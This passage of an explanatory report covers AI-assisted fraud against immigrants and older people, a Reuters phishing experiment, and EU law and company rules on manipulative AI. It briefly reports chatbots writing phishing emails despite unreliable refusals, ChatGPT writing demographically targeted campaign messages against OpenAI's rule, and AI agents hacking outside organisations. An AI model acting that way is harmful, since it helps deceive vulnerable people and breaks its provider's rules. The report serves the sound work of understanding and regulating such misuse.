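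One reader objected underneath Retraction Watch's story that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym, and that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it. That is true of some of the replies, such as a case for better trains in the United States, which depends on facts about trains. But testimony isn't evidence if the witness doesn't exist. Readers also know that a pseudonym withholds information, whereas "I am a sexual assault survivor" gives them information they can't check.

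By Susser and colleagues' standard, a practice can be manipulative whether or not it persuades the reader, so the accounts posing as Latinos qualify even with 150 views and no likes. If only the results counted, the Reddit replies would be worse, since they did earn deltas. Reach matters when judging how much damage an operation did and how much effort it's worth spending to stop the next one.

Fake members can also hurt the people they imitate. A man who writes on r/ChangeMyView about being abused as a boy may now have to convince readers that he's real. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A Chinese mother in California who writes to a YouTuber might face the same suspicion. This loss of trust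 is a plausible harm, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Anyone who dismissed a stranger's post about Scottish independence as Iranian propaganda would also nearly always have been insulting a real person, most likely a Scot. If Iranian accounts wrote 4 per cent of those posts, or even 8 per cent, more than nine in ten came from somebody else.

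## Fraud aimed at immigrants and older people

The Iranian operators posed as Latinos to sway opinion. In the United States, fraudsters use similar disguises to take immigrants' savings, usually by pretending to be immigration lawyers. The trick is old, but complaints have doubled since Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and some of the fake lawyers now use AI-generated faces and voices. Many discussions of AI and fraud also treat older people as easy targets, though the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds.

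### How a false lawyer won Jasmir Urbina's trust

Jasmir Urbina fled Nicaragua in 2022 and lived legally in New Orleans with her husband while she waited for her asylum hearing, scheduled for 24 November 2025. As the date approached, she read that federal agents were arresting people at immigration courts, and she began looking for a Spanish speaker who could help. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported her story in April 2026 after checking it with her husband and examining her documents.

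Urbina found a Facebook post advertising the services of Catholic Charities, a large aid organisation that helps immigrants. The post came from fraudsters with no connection to the charity, but because they used its name, Urbina didn't have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar law firm. After a few clicks she was on WhatsApp with someone calling herself "Susan Millan", who claimed to have a law degree and whose photograph showed a small library in the background.

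Millan mentioned a sick husband, two children and a supportive church, which put Urbina at ease. She also asked for a lot of paperwork, including five character references, and charged fees for passing it on. Real immigration cases also involve forms and fees, so these demands probably made the service more convincing. Urbina and her husband used Zelle, a payment app, to pay nearly $10,000 that they had been saving for their first home.

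On 21 November Urbina attended a hearing by video. She spent five minutes explaining her fear of going home. The man listening wore a green uniform with what looked like government insignia and sat in front of an American flag. The next day Millan told her she had "won residency". Urbina asked whether she should still go to court on the 24th, and Millan told her there was no need, then stopped replying.

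Urbina reported the fraud to local and federal authorities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had scheduled a video check-in with her for December but changed it to an in-person meeting, and agents arrested her when she arrived. In January officers shackled her hands and feet and put her on a plane to Nicaragua. The sequence doesn't prove that her complaint led to her arrest, since she had also missed her court date. In April another supposed lawyer called her in Nicaragua, mentioned a bishop at Catholic Charities, and eventually asked for money.

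This is affinity fraud. A Catholic charity's name and a few remarks about church were enough to make Millan seem like someone from Urbina's world, without her having to claim that she was a Nicaraguan asylum seeker. ProPublica's other cases follow the same pattern. José Aguilar, a factory worker from El Salvador, remembers telling his fake lawyer that he was a man of faith with a transplanted heart, and that he was borrowing the $15,000 fee. In one of their last conversations, the fraudster thanked God for approving his paperwork. Mariela, a Honduran mother whose daughter was in detention, lost more than $18,000 to a group that included a fake priest.

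Some fraudsters also have information about their victims. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *She thought an immigration lawyer was helping her family* (2026), Yoselin Alvarez Raudales describes joining a waiting list for help from Catholic Charities in Dallas in 2023. In July 2025 a man phoned her and said he worked there. He knew that her asylum case had failed, information that isn't normally public. She trusted him because of both and paid $5,700. She then received letters from a "Mr. Jaddou", the supposed director of the immigration service, although the real director of that name had left months earlier. She is now taking her children back to Honduras.

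It's hard to tell from such stories which detail mattered most. An Ecuadorian asylum seeker in New Jersey saw the same charity's name, received a message in Spanish, and gave his name and immigration number. He pulled out only when a "lawyer" kept pressing him for a photo of his passport (Ojeda, 2026, *New York Prosecutors Warn of Rising Facebook and WhatsApp Scams Targeting Immigrants*). Chris Ross of Catholic Charities thinks desperation matters more than any technique. The asylum seeker and Alvarez Raudales had both been waiting a long time for legal help when a fraudster offered it immediately.

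### "Notarios" and the fear of reporting

Americans often call this kind of crime *notario fraud*. In the United States, a notary public mostly witnesses signatures and doesn't need to know any law, but in many Latin American countries a *notario público* is the equivalent of a lawyer. Someone who advertises in Spanish as a *notario* can therefore seem to offer legal expertise without explicitly claiming it. An honest translator could cause the same confusion by accident by translating "notary public" word for word.

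The label now covers false immigration lawyers in general. Millan claimed a law degree, so the mistranslation had no obvious part in deceiving Urbina.

Angel Leal, an immigration lawyer near Miami, told WLRN's *Scammers are using AI to trick vulnerable immigrants, lawyer says* (2026) that fraudsters count on people without legal status not going to the authorities. Fear of deportation makes these victims want a lawyer quickly, and it also gives them an unusually strong reason not to report a false one. Exploiting such a weakness is part of what separates manipulation from ordinary salesmanship. Urbina's arrest probably made victims more afraid to come forward.

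ProPublica analysed more than 6,200 complaints that victims and their advocates made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. The FTC received about 960 immigration complaints a year from the start of 2021 until the 2024 election, and nearly 2,000 in 2025. Over five years, people reported losing at least $94.4 million.

The true losses are certainly higher, because many victims never complain and some complaints give no amount. The doubling is less certain, because lawyers' associations and state attorneys general published many warnings in 2025, which may have made people who read them more likely to complain. But immigrants also had more reason than before to avoid the government, and other evidence points to a real increase. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Immigration Scam Surge Threatens Clients and Legal Providers* (2026) reports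 that about a third of Catholic Charities' agencies had encountered people misusing their names or logos. The association dates the wave of more organised schemes to the middle of 2025.

The dollar total also leaves out the harm to victims' immigration cases. If a fraudster takes $5,000 and files nothing, the victim may lose the right to stay in the country.

### The cloned lawyer

Leal had a large social media following and regularly appeared on a Spanish-language court show, so fraudsters had plenty of footage to copy. Since October 2025, they have made AI videos in which he seems to promise residency or citizenship on impossible terms. In one, he stands beside Trump and says the president has given him permission to help all immigrants. The Miami Herald's *Scammers steal identity of renowned Miami attorney to target immigrants* found a fake Leal account on TikTok with 243,900 followers,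 nearly as many as the real one's 259,000. One video from May 2026 had almost 500,000 views.

In the comments under these videos, one man wrote that his son was in detention and had committed no crime, and the false Leal asked for his phone number. The accounts told dozens of people to message them privately. The real Leal deleted his WhatsApp account, although his clients relied on it, and on some days more than 100 people call his office about the fraud. A legal resident of the Bronx reportedly lost $4,820 to the false Leal, according to the AI Incident Database.

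In the videos, mouths lag behind words, on-screen text has spelling mistakes, and some clips are labeled as AI-generated. People still asked for help in the comments. As in the Delhi experiment, labels seem to offer little protection, perhaps least of all to people who badly want the message to be true.

### Where AI's role is confirmed, and where it isn't

The evidence is strongest for video and voice, because Leal can compare the clips with what he really said and reporters have examined many of them. *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026) reports that after Mohammad Saleem, another immigration lawyer, posted a TikTok video warning people about impostors, a false account published an AI copy of it that directed viewers to a fraudulent WhatsApp number.

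There is reasonable evidence that scammers use AI-generated still images. ProPublica's review of Millan's photograph suggested that AI had generated it. In Mother Jones' *The Scammers Profiting off Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026), several lawyers say that pictures of attorneys and smiling clients on fraudulent websites also look AI-made.

AI's role in the staged hearings is less clear. In WLRN's *Scammers use AI to impersonate immigration attorneys to dupe immigrants*, Leal says that fraudsters have used AI to produce fake hearings on Zoom. But the best-documented hearings seem to have required only costumes and props. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged five people with running a fake law firm. The defendants and others allegedly wore judges' robes and border officers' uniforms and sat in front of agency seals and flags. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District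 of New York doesn't mention AI in its account of the charges. Four of the defendants have pleaded not guilty, ABC7 New York reports.

The evidence is thinnest for AI-written chat. Ross believes that some victims think they're talking to a real person when they aren't. The Washington Examiner's *Scams involving AI bots posing as immigration lawyers rise amid deportations* reports that more chatbots are posing as lawyers, but bases this on "anecdotal accounts". Rabiyah's newsroom exchanged messages with a false Saleem whose replies seemed human, but a good chatbot's replies would too. The automatic Spanish greeting that the man in New Jersey received could have been a stock reply, which any shop can set up on WhatsApp.

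More direct testimony comes from a different kind of fraud. Three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in South-East Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. Some people in immigration fraud very likely do the same. But the defendants arrested in the New York case come from Colombia and presumably didn't need a machine to write Spanish. A chatbot would mainly help a group like that by letting one person deceive more people at once.

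In 2025 the FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time, according to PPC Land. It recorded 22,364, about 2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses. The count probably misses AI-written chat more often than AI-made video, because a victim may notice an odd mouth in a video but has little chance of noticing that a model wrote a polite text message.

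### The response up to December 2026

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an "all-out war" on immigration scammers. *DHS Plans "All-Out War" on Immigration Scammers as Fraud Complaints Double* (Roy and McSwane, 2026) reports that DHS investigators had asked about cases in ProPublica's story, including Urbina's, and were looking for web addresses, WhatsApp numbers and Zelle details that might identify the culprits. DHS also oversees ICE, which had deported Urbina six months earlier. The department's tip line for reporting impersonators, whose number spells "DHS-2-ICE", won't reassure many undocumented victims.

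Arrests have been rare, and Mother Jones describes the New York prosecution as an exception. One reason is that local police can have trouble getting help from other authorities. In Kenner, Louisiana, police arrested a man accused of taking more than $6,000 from a Honduran mother over 11 months. They suspected there were more victims because his bank records showed about $250,000 going to a Colombian bank, but their chief said he struggled to get federal and Florida authorities to help with a search warrant for the man's laptop. Other fraudsters may be outside the country. A website that copied a Florida lawyer's address was registered in Turkey.

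In April 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for a direct way to report criminal impostors and for checks that accounts claiming to represent an organisation are where that organisation is. Meta agreed to remove the accounts his office had flagged, according to *Facebook to remove imposter accounts tied to immigration scams, DA's office says* (Katersky, 2026).

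Removal is slow and doesn't last. Leal's hired takedown company removed more than 6,600 false videos and profiles in June, WLRN reports, but new ones kept appearing. Saleem began reporting one false TikTok account in August 2024, and it was still running in April 2026. By October, Rabiyah had found 21 accounts using his name, face or videos, and 16 were still active. TikTok told the Miami Herald that it had removed 97.7 per cent of videos breaking its fraud rules before any user reported them. If that is a share of the videos TikTok removed, as such figures usually are, it doesn't count the ones TikTok missed.

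Adonia Simpson of the American Bar Association told Krajelis (2026), in *Need and Greed*, that fraudsters had started with false contracts, moved on to false government notices, and were now faking whole hearings.

### Nine phishing emails and 108 older volunteers

The immigration cases show what fraudsters do, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many people saw Millan's advertisement and scrolled past. An experiment can measure the success rate, and in 2025 Reuters ran one with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away private information). Carrier Management reprinted the results with a description of the method.

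Reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails aimed at older Americans. One invited them to learn about a fake charity that offered the elderly care and companionship. The reporters picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive, and Heiding sent several to each of 108 volunteers. The volunteers came from a retirement community in southern California and a computer club in the north of the state, and had agreed to take part in a study of emails. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining the test.

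About 11 per cent, or roughly 12 people, clicked. Five of the nine emails got clicks. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had received an offer of discounts for seniors. He couldn't explain why he had clicked and said he didn't really need a discount.

The test's firmest finding is that the chatbots' refusals to write such emails were unreliable, although this applies to the models of 2025. The click rate supports fewer conclusions than the headlines suggested. With so few people, chance alone could easily have produced a rate anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. The volunteers also weren't typical of older Americans, since members of a computer club probably know more about email than most people their age. And a person who clicks can still close the page before losing any money.

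A more basic problem is that the study had nothing to compare the 11 per cent with. To find out whether AI makes phishing more dangerous for older people in particular, researchers would need to send AI-written and human-written emails to both older and younger people. Reuters and Heiding sent only AI-written emails, and only to older people. They also didn't send a general email for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether mentioning companionship or senior discounts made any difference.

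Reuters does mention that 5.8 per cent of the simulated scam emails in a security company's tests of its clients' staff succeeded. The older volunteers' rate was about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because the company counted emails, while Reuters counted people, each of whom received several. If every volunteer got four emails and nobody clicked twice, their rate per email would be under 3 per cent. The employees also received different messages, at work.

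In an earlier study, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to university students and found that those written by ChatGPT were as effective as those written by people. This suggests that fraudsters, like propagandists, mainly gain cheap labour from a model, and that students click on such emails too.

### Are older people easier to defraud?

European law treats age as a possible vulnerability that AI must not exploit, and most people would agree that a confused man of 90 needs protection. But older people in general are not necessarily easy to fool, and whether the figures suggest they are depends on whether one counts victims or dollars lost.

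Americans aged 60 and over made 201,266 complaints to the FBI about internet crime in 2025 and reported losing $7.75 billion, 59 per cent more than the year before, according to HousingWire. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $20,700 across all ages. People in their thirties and forties made more complaints, Fox News reports, but lost only $4.6 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for Americans over 50. Older people make up roughly a quarter of the population, but they made about 20 per cent of all complaints and suffered 37 per cent of the losses.

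Some very large losses pull the average up. More than 12,400 of the older victims lost over $100,000 each. The median loss, which the FTC publishes by age, gives a better idea of an ordinary case. AARP reports that in 2024 it was $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for people in their twenties. *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* reports that the median for people in their twenties fell to $305 in 2025.

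The FTC also records how many of the people who reported a fraud lost money. *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* (Shimpi) charts this for Illinois, and the table lists those figures beside the national ones.

| Measure | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fraud and had lost money (Illinois, 2025) | 41.5% (19 and under) | 16.0% (80 and over) |
| Median loss (Illinois, 2025) | $129 (19 and under) | $1,500 (80 and over) |
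| Median loss (United States, 2024) | $417 (twenties) | $1,000 (seventies) |
| Total loss reported to the FBI (2025) | $4.6 billion (thirties and forties) | $7.7 billion (60 and over) |

Shimpi's title slightly overstates the finding. The 41.5 per cent is a share of the young people who filed a report, not of all young people in Illinois. A teenager who spots a fraud probably just deletes it, while a woman of 82 may report a call that didn't fool her. If so, the reports make young people seem to fall for fraud more often than they do. Asking a random sample of people about every attempt they remember would be fairer to both groups.

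The loss figures are consistent with people of all ages falling for frauds and older people losing more because they have more money. A pensioner with $100,000 in savings can lose all of it, while a teenager usually doesn't have that much to lose. Larger losses therefore don't show that older people are more gullible, but their savings still give fraudsters a strong reason to target them.

Both agencies also depend on people reporting fraud. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* cites an FTC estimate that older Americans' true losses could be as high as $81.5 billion in a year. The large gap between that upper estimate and the reported total mainly shows how little anyone knows about unreported fraud. The category "60 and over" also includes people as different as a 61-year-old finance director and a widower with dementia. Isolation, illness or a recent bereavement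 would probably predict vulnerability to fraud better than age, but neither agency sorts its complaints by these factors.

### Safeguards for immigrants

The usual advice to check that a lawyer is real is not enough, because a state bar's directory would have confirmed that Angel Leal is a lawyer in good standing. AILA therefore recommends checking that the person works for the organisation and that the organisation knows about the advertisement. Catholic Charities tells people to phone or visit an office. A call to the Dallas office could have exposed the man who rang Alvarez Raudales, if she had found the number herself.

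This advice works best when it reaches people away from the platforms. Fraudsters have copied Saleem's warning about impostors, and a fake Leal has told viewers to be "very careful of scammers impersonating us". A flyer in a church hall or clinic is harder to imitate. AILA offers a flyer in seven languages, including Spanish, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and Catholic Charities distributes its own at local branches. A language model could cheaply add more languages, as long as someone who reads them checks the translations.

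Specific facts may be more useful than a general warning. The immigration service doesn't use WhatsApp, and Catholic Charities doesn't contact people there to ask for money over Zelle. No honest lawyer guarantees a result. Any of these facts would have given Urbina a reason to stop before she paid.

None of these groups has published a test of whether its advice prevents losses, though such a test wouldn't be difficult. A charity could give the flyer to randomly chosen people on its waiting list and later ask everyone on the list whether they had paid an impostor.

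Reporting needs a different remedy, because victims already know they have lost money. Bragg's office runs announcements in Spanish and English encouraging people to report immigration fraud whatever their status. The announcements are sensible, but a local prosecutor can't promise what ICE will do. Shorter waiting lists for free legal help might prevent more fraud than any announcement, since false lawyers appeal to people largely because they are available.

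### Safeguards for older people

Teaching people to spot bad spelling is of little use now that a chatbot can write a clean email, and it would not prevent most of the losses. Investment fraud cost older Americans $3.52 billion in 2025, and fake technical support another $1.04 billion, according to HousingWire. These frauds often run for weeks and involve many conversations. The median loss is $2,210 for frauds that begin with a phone call and $650 for those that begin on social media, according to FTC figures reported by Fox Business. Hanging up and calling the bank or the grandchild back on a known number is therefore a better habit than studying a message's wording.

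Safeguards on payments have an advantage over advice because they can work after someone has believed the lie. The retired doctor who clicked on the discount offer had fallen for a real fraud the Christmas before, when he gave his card details to pay a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency account for the largest total losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. These payments are usually harder to reverse than card charges. A bank could hold an unusually large transfer for a day, or call a relative the customer has named in advance. These checks would suit younger customers just as well, and applying them to all ages might be less insulting than a rule only for older people.

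One blocked card payment is weak evidence that such holds would save much money, and they would also delay many legitimate transfers. A bank could test whether the holds are worthwhile by applying them to large transfers for a random group of customers and comparing that group's losses with those of its other customers.

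## What European law and AI companies forbid

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, bans some uses of AI outright, and the first two bans on its list concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), the *manipulation ban*, covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. Article 5(1)(b), the *exploitation ban*, covers AI systems that take advantage of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to the company that supplies a system and to whoever uses it.

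The Act doesn't define most of the terms that matter. The fullest explanation is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, which asks authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word, as Germany's regulator points out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. (The two bans are easy to confuse. The German page lists the conditions for the manipulation ban twice, the second time under the exploitation ban.)

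### The manipulation ban, element by element

An authority has to establish three things about an AI system that someone has supplied or used: that the system used a forbidden technique, that the technique had the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, and that the distorted behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must connect all three.

**The technique** can be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, have little to do with written messages. The European Commission's example of a purposefully manipulative technique is much closer to microtargeting. In it, a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages that influence their choices to the point of significant harm. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information,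 as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A model might, for example, learn manipulative behaviour from its training data. According to the guidelines, a model that occasionally produces false information may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. That leniency doesn't extend to systems used in sensitive areas such as health and elections, so a provider couldn't rely on it for a voting-information bot that gives wrong answers in Spanish.

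The technique doesn't have to be hidden either, because the Act's preamble includes influence that people notice but can't control or resist. European law is closer here to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues. An AI that copied Mike's open guilt trip could in principle be using the kind of technique the Act covers, but the ban wouldn't apply, because a cancelled trip to New York isn't significant harm.

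**The distortion** has to be substantial, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but they can look at particular individuals if the messages are highly personal. They can act before the distortion has happened, as long as it's likely.

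An authority would find this element hard to prove for tailoring alone, because in the large British experiments personal information added less than half a percentage point to the shift in opinion. It would have a much better case against a lie than against a true message with a well-chosen theme.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines suggest considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Losing one's savings is probably serious enough to count, but a bruise isn't.

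Political manipulation is hard to fit under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, which requires significant harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives political profiling as an example of something that could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. A covert campaign that only changed people's opinions of Iran would therefore probably fall outside the ban, however dishonest its accounts were, though the ban might cover one that incited violence against a minority.

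### Whose weaknesses the exploitation ban covers

The exploitation ban covers systems that exploit a weakness people have because of their age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the system uses. To be banned, a system must also materially distort those people's behaviour, or aim to, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. But an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since these groups are legally presumed to be less able to protect themselves already.

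A social or economic situation can be lasting or temporary. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples, and the European Commission adds unemployment, heavy debt and migration status. Someone in Jasmir Urbina's position would therefore have a strong claim to protection in Europe if a fraudster used AI to exploit her fear of deportation.

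The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, although loneliness may predict fraud losses better than age does. Sex isn't on the list of vulnerabilities either, so a system that exploited pregnant women's fears would be prohibited only if it met the stricter conditions of the manipulation ban. The model of a person's phone or the size of their city is too general to identify a vulnerable group, but a postcode in a poor area can be a proxy for one.

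The guidelines say only that older people "might suffer from reduced cognitive capacities", which is more careful than much writing about age and fraud. Their examples include systems that steer older people towards unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments. A message to a 75-year-old about flu is not exploitation merely because of her age.

The Commission also gives examples of lawful systems, and they are fairly generous:

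- Advertisers can use AI to personalise ads to people's preferences, provided they don't use forbidden techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways.
- A company can send its staff fake phishing emails as training, even though these manipulate people without their knowledge, because they do no significant harm.
- A chatbot can use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it.

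The last example, surprisingly, permits covert influence on people's decisions because the result is good for them. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation. The AI Act mainly addresses harm, and it allows a lot of influence that is disrespectful but not harmful.

### One loan offer to people in debt

Suppose a lender asks a language model for a message to people who are behind on their bills. The model writes, "Behind on your bills? You could have €1,000 in your account tomorrow." Whether the message is lawful depends almost entirely on how the lender uses it.

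A hypothetical lender charges €250 a month on a €1,000 loan and lets borrowers renew it by paying only the charge. After six months of renewals, a borrower has paid €1,500 and still owes €1,000. Some countries would forbid such a loan however it was advertised. The lender uses AI to find people who have just missed a payment and to write each of them a message about the shame of falling behind. It targets these people because earlier campaigns showed that they rarely compare prices.

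1. *Is there an AI system in use?* Yes, one that both selects the readers and writes to them.
2. *Does it exploit a listed vulnerability?* Probably. Heavy debt can count, and the lender chose these people because desperation makes them less careful. The guidelines have a very similar example, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in dire financial situations in poor postcodes.
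3. *Does it materially distort behaviour?* Probably, if people who would otherwise have asked their creditors for more time borrow instead. Evidence from the lender's own tests would help.
4. *Is significant harm likely?* Yes, for people who were already in debt and now lose €250 a month.

A credit union could send the same sentence to offer a loan of €1,000 at 12 per cent a year, repaid over twelve months at a total cost of about €66. The loan would replace the borrower's more expensive debts. The credit union states the cost in the message and turns down people who can't afford the repayments. This offer should be allowed, because the European Commission says banks can use a client's age or economic situation when they comply with the other relevant laws and the service is designed to support vulnerable people and benefits them.

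The difficult case is a lender that offers an expensive loan, states the €250 monthly charge in large type, and advertises to people in debt because they are the ones who want the loan. I don't expect many authorities to start with such a case, because they have been instructed to interpret the bans narrowly. EU consumer law is more promising, because it doesn't require significant harm and treats even accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

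Now suppose the lender targets all adults, but the platform's algorithm shows the ad mostly to poor people. Under the guidelines, accidental bias of this kind isn't automatically exploitation. But it can be if the lender learns about unlawful discrimination, knows that serious harm is likely and does nothing. This gives lenders a reason to check who sees their ads, but it may also discourage them from checking, because the test depends partly on what they know.

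The Act doesn't apply if a person picks the readers and writes the message without AI, even though the harm to the borrower would be the same.

### Large fines and no cases

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine would therefore be €350,000 for a small lender with a turnover of €5 million, and €140 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

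National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, even if they are not a victim.

A year after the bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum also found that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies. The Commission's review found no reported breaches, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary.

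These two sources give different dates for when enforcement could begin. The think tank's date is August 2025, while the Portuguese summary lists the enforcement rules as not yet applicable in June 2026. Each is partly right, because the provisions on fines took effect in August 2025 but most of the rules on investigating AI systems took effect a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of its own enforcement. The absence of cases before then is therefore weak evidence about how many companies were breaking the rules.

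In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation, which does not concern targeted messages, as the first test of the AI Act.

An amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the two older bans and added one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new ban took effect on 2 December. The amendment also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, until December 2027. Lenders' scoring models don't have to meet those rules until then, but the ban on exploiting people in debt already applies.

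### Sensitive data and children

The AI Act mostly concerns what a system does to people. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, limits how platforms choose who sees an advertisement. It has two bans that matter for targeting:

- A platform can't show people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation.
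- A platform can't use profiling at all to show ads to someone it is reasonably certain is a minor.

Sex and age are not sensitive data under these rules, so an advertiser can still ask a platform to show an ad to women over 60, but not to Muslims or people with diabetes. American law, by contrast, is strictest about ads for housing, jobs and credit, whatever data the platform uses.

The obvious way around such a ban is to target people by a proxy for the sensitive trait. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation and so deserves the same protection as other sensitive data. LinkedIn once let advertisers target members of particular groups on its site, and campaigners complained that membership could reveal a person's politics or religion. LinkedIn withdrew the option in Europe in 2024,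 after the Commission had asked it for information.

The law is less clear when the proxy is the ad's wording. The Corsica experiment found that wording can change who sees an ad, even when the advertiser doesn't target anyone. If a supermarket's ad mentions Ramadan and the algorithm learns to show it mainly to Muslims, the supermarket hasn't used any sensitive data. The platform arguably has, but proving it would require access to the algorithm's predictions.

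### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, is stricter and has applied since 10 October 2025. Each political ad must carry a label and a notice that states who paid for it, which vote it concerns, and whether it is targeted. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it directly from those people, with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data, even with consent, and targeting anyone at least a year below voting age. The restrictions also cover ad delivery, so they apply even when an advertiser lets an algorithm choose who sees the ad.

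A party could still buy the same ad for everyone in a region. It could also use a language model to write different versions for students and pensioners, as long as it didn't unlawfully use their personal data to decide who saw which version.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the EU's regulation on political advertising began to apply. It objected to the broad definition of political advertising and to the difficulty of keeping track of every local election. Meta announced a similar decision in July 2025, blaming "unworkable requirements", and ended political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU that October. Both companies chose to stop, as the regulation doesn't ban political advertising.

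Supporters of strict rules can argue that voters have lost very little. Parties can still post, hold meetings, knock on doors, and buy television time where the law allows it. Foreign governments can no longer reach people's feeds by buying ordinary ads, at least if the platforms detect the attempt. An American experiment gives this argument some support. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or views of the candidates.

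The same result also undermines the claim that voters needed protection, because if the ads had no detectable effect, removing them didn't save anyone from manipulation. But the result comes from a presidential election, in which almost everyone already had an opinion of the candidates, and an unknown candidate for a town council has more to gain from an ad.

The main argument against withdrawing political ads is that it hurts new parties more than large ones, which already have followers they can reach for free. Fowler and colleagues found in 2021 that many more American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly those running for lower offices. Meta's ban also covers social issues such as health, immigration and the environment, so it can stop a charity from advertising its views on asylum law even when no election is near.

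On balance, small campaigns have the stronger complaint. The experiments on tailoring suggest that microtargeting gave campaigns only a modest advantage, so removing it protects voters only modestly, while losing a cheap way to reach strangers seriously hurts a campaign without followers. But the companies deserve much of the blame, because they could have offered labelled, untargeted political ads. That would have avoided the consent rules, though not the paperwork or the uncertainty about what counts as political.

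### The rule that ChatGPT didn't follow

AI companies wrote their own rules before any of this applied. In March 2023 OpenAI banned using its models to produce campaign materials in large quantities, or to produce any "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". This was probably the most direct rule against demographic tailoring that any large AI company had adopted.

In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that ChatGPT didn't follow OpenAI's rule against writing campaign messages for particular demographic groups. Its reporters asked for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and ChatGPT wrote one about economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for their families. When they asked for a case that would convince a city-dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden, it produced a list of policies that included action on climate change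 and relief from student debt.

The test shows that the written rule didn't stop ChatGPT from producing these messages. The Post was checking whether the safeguard worked at all, so it didn't measure how often ChatGPT complied with such requests. It also didn't test whether the messages would have persuaded anyone. They read like generic campaign leaflets, with themes that any consultant would associate with those groups.

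Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, gave the Post a reasonable explanation for the delay. The company wanted a safeguard that wouldn't also block disease-prevention campaigns or small-business marketing. A model can easily recognise the words "vote for", but a rule against tailoring text to demographics would also block the flu letter.

### What four companies prohibit

Under European law, AI companies are now expected to have such rules. The European Commission says providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, ban forbidden practices in their terms of use, and act when they learn that a customer is breaking those terms.

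The table compares policies that four companies published in 2024 and 2025. Meta's is the policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models.

| Company | Targeting and tailoring | Impersonation | Exploiting vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans political campaigning and lobbying altogether; no general ban on tailoring | Bans it, along with using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people | Bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
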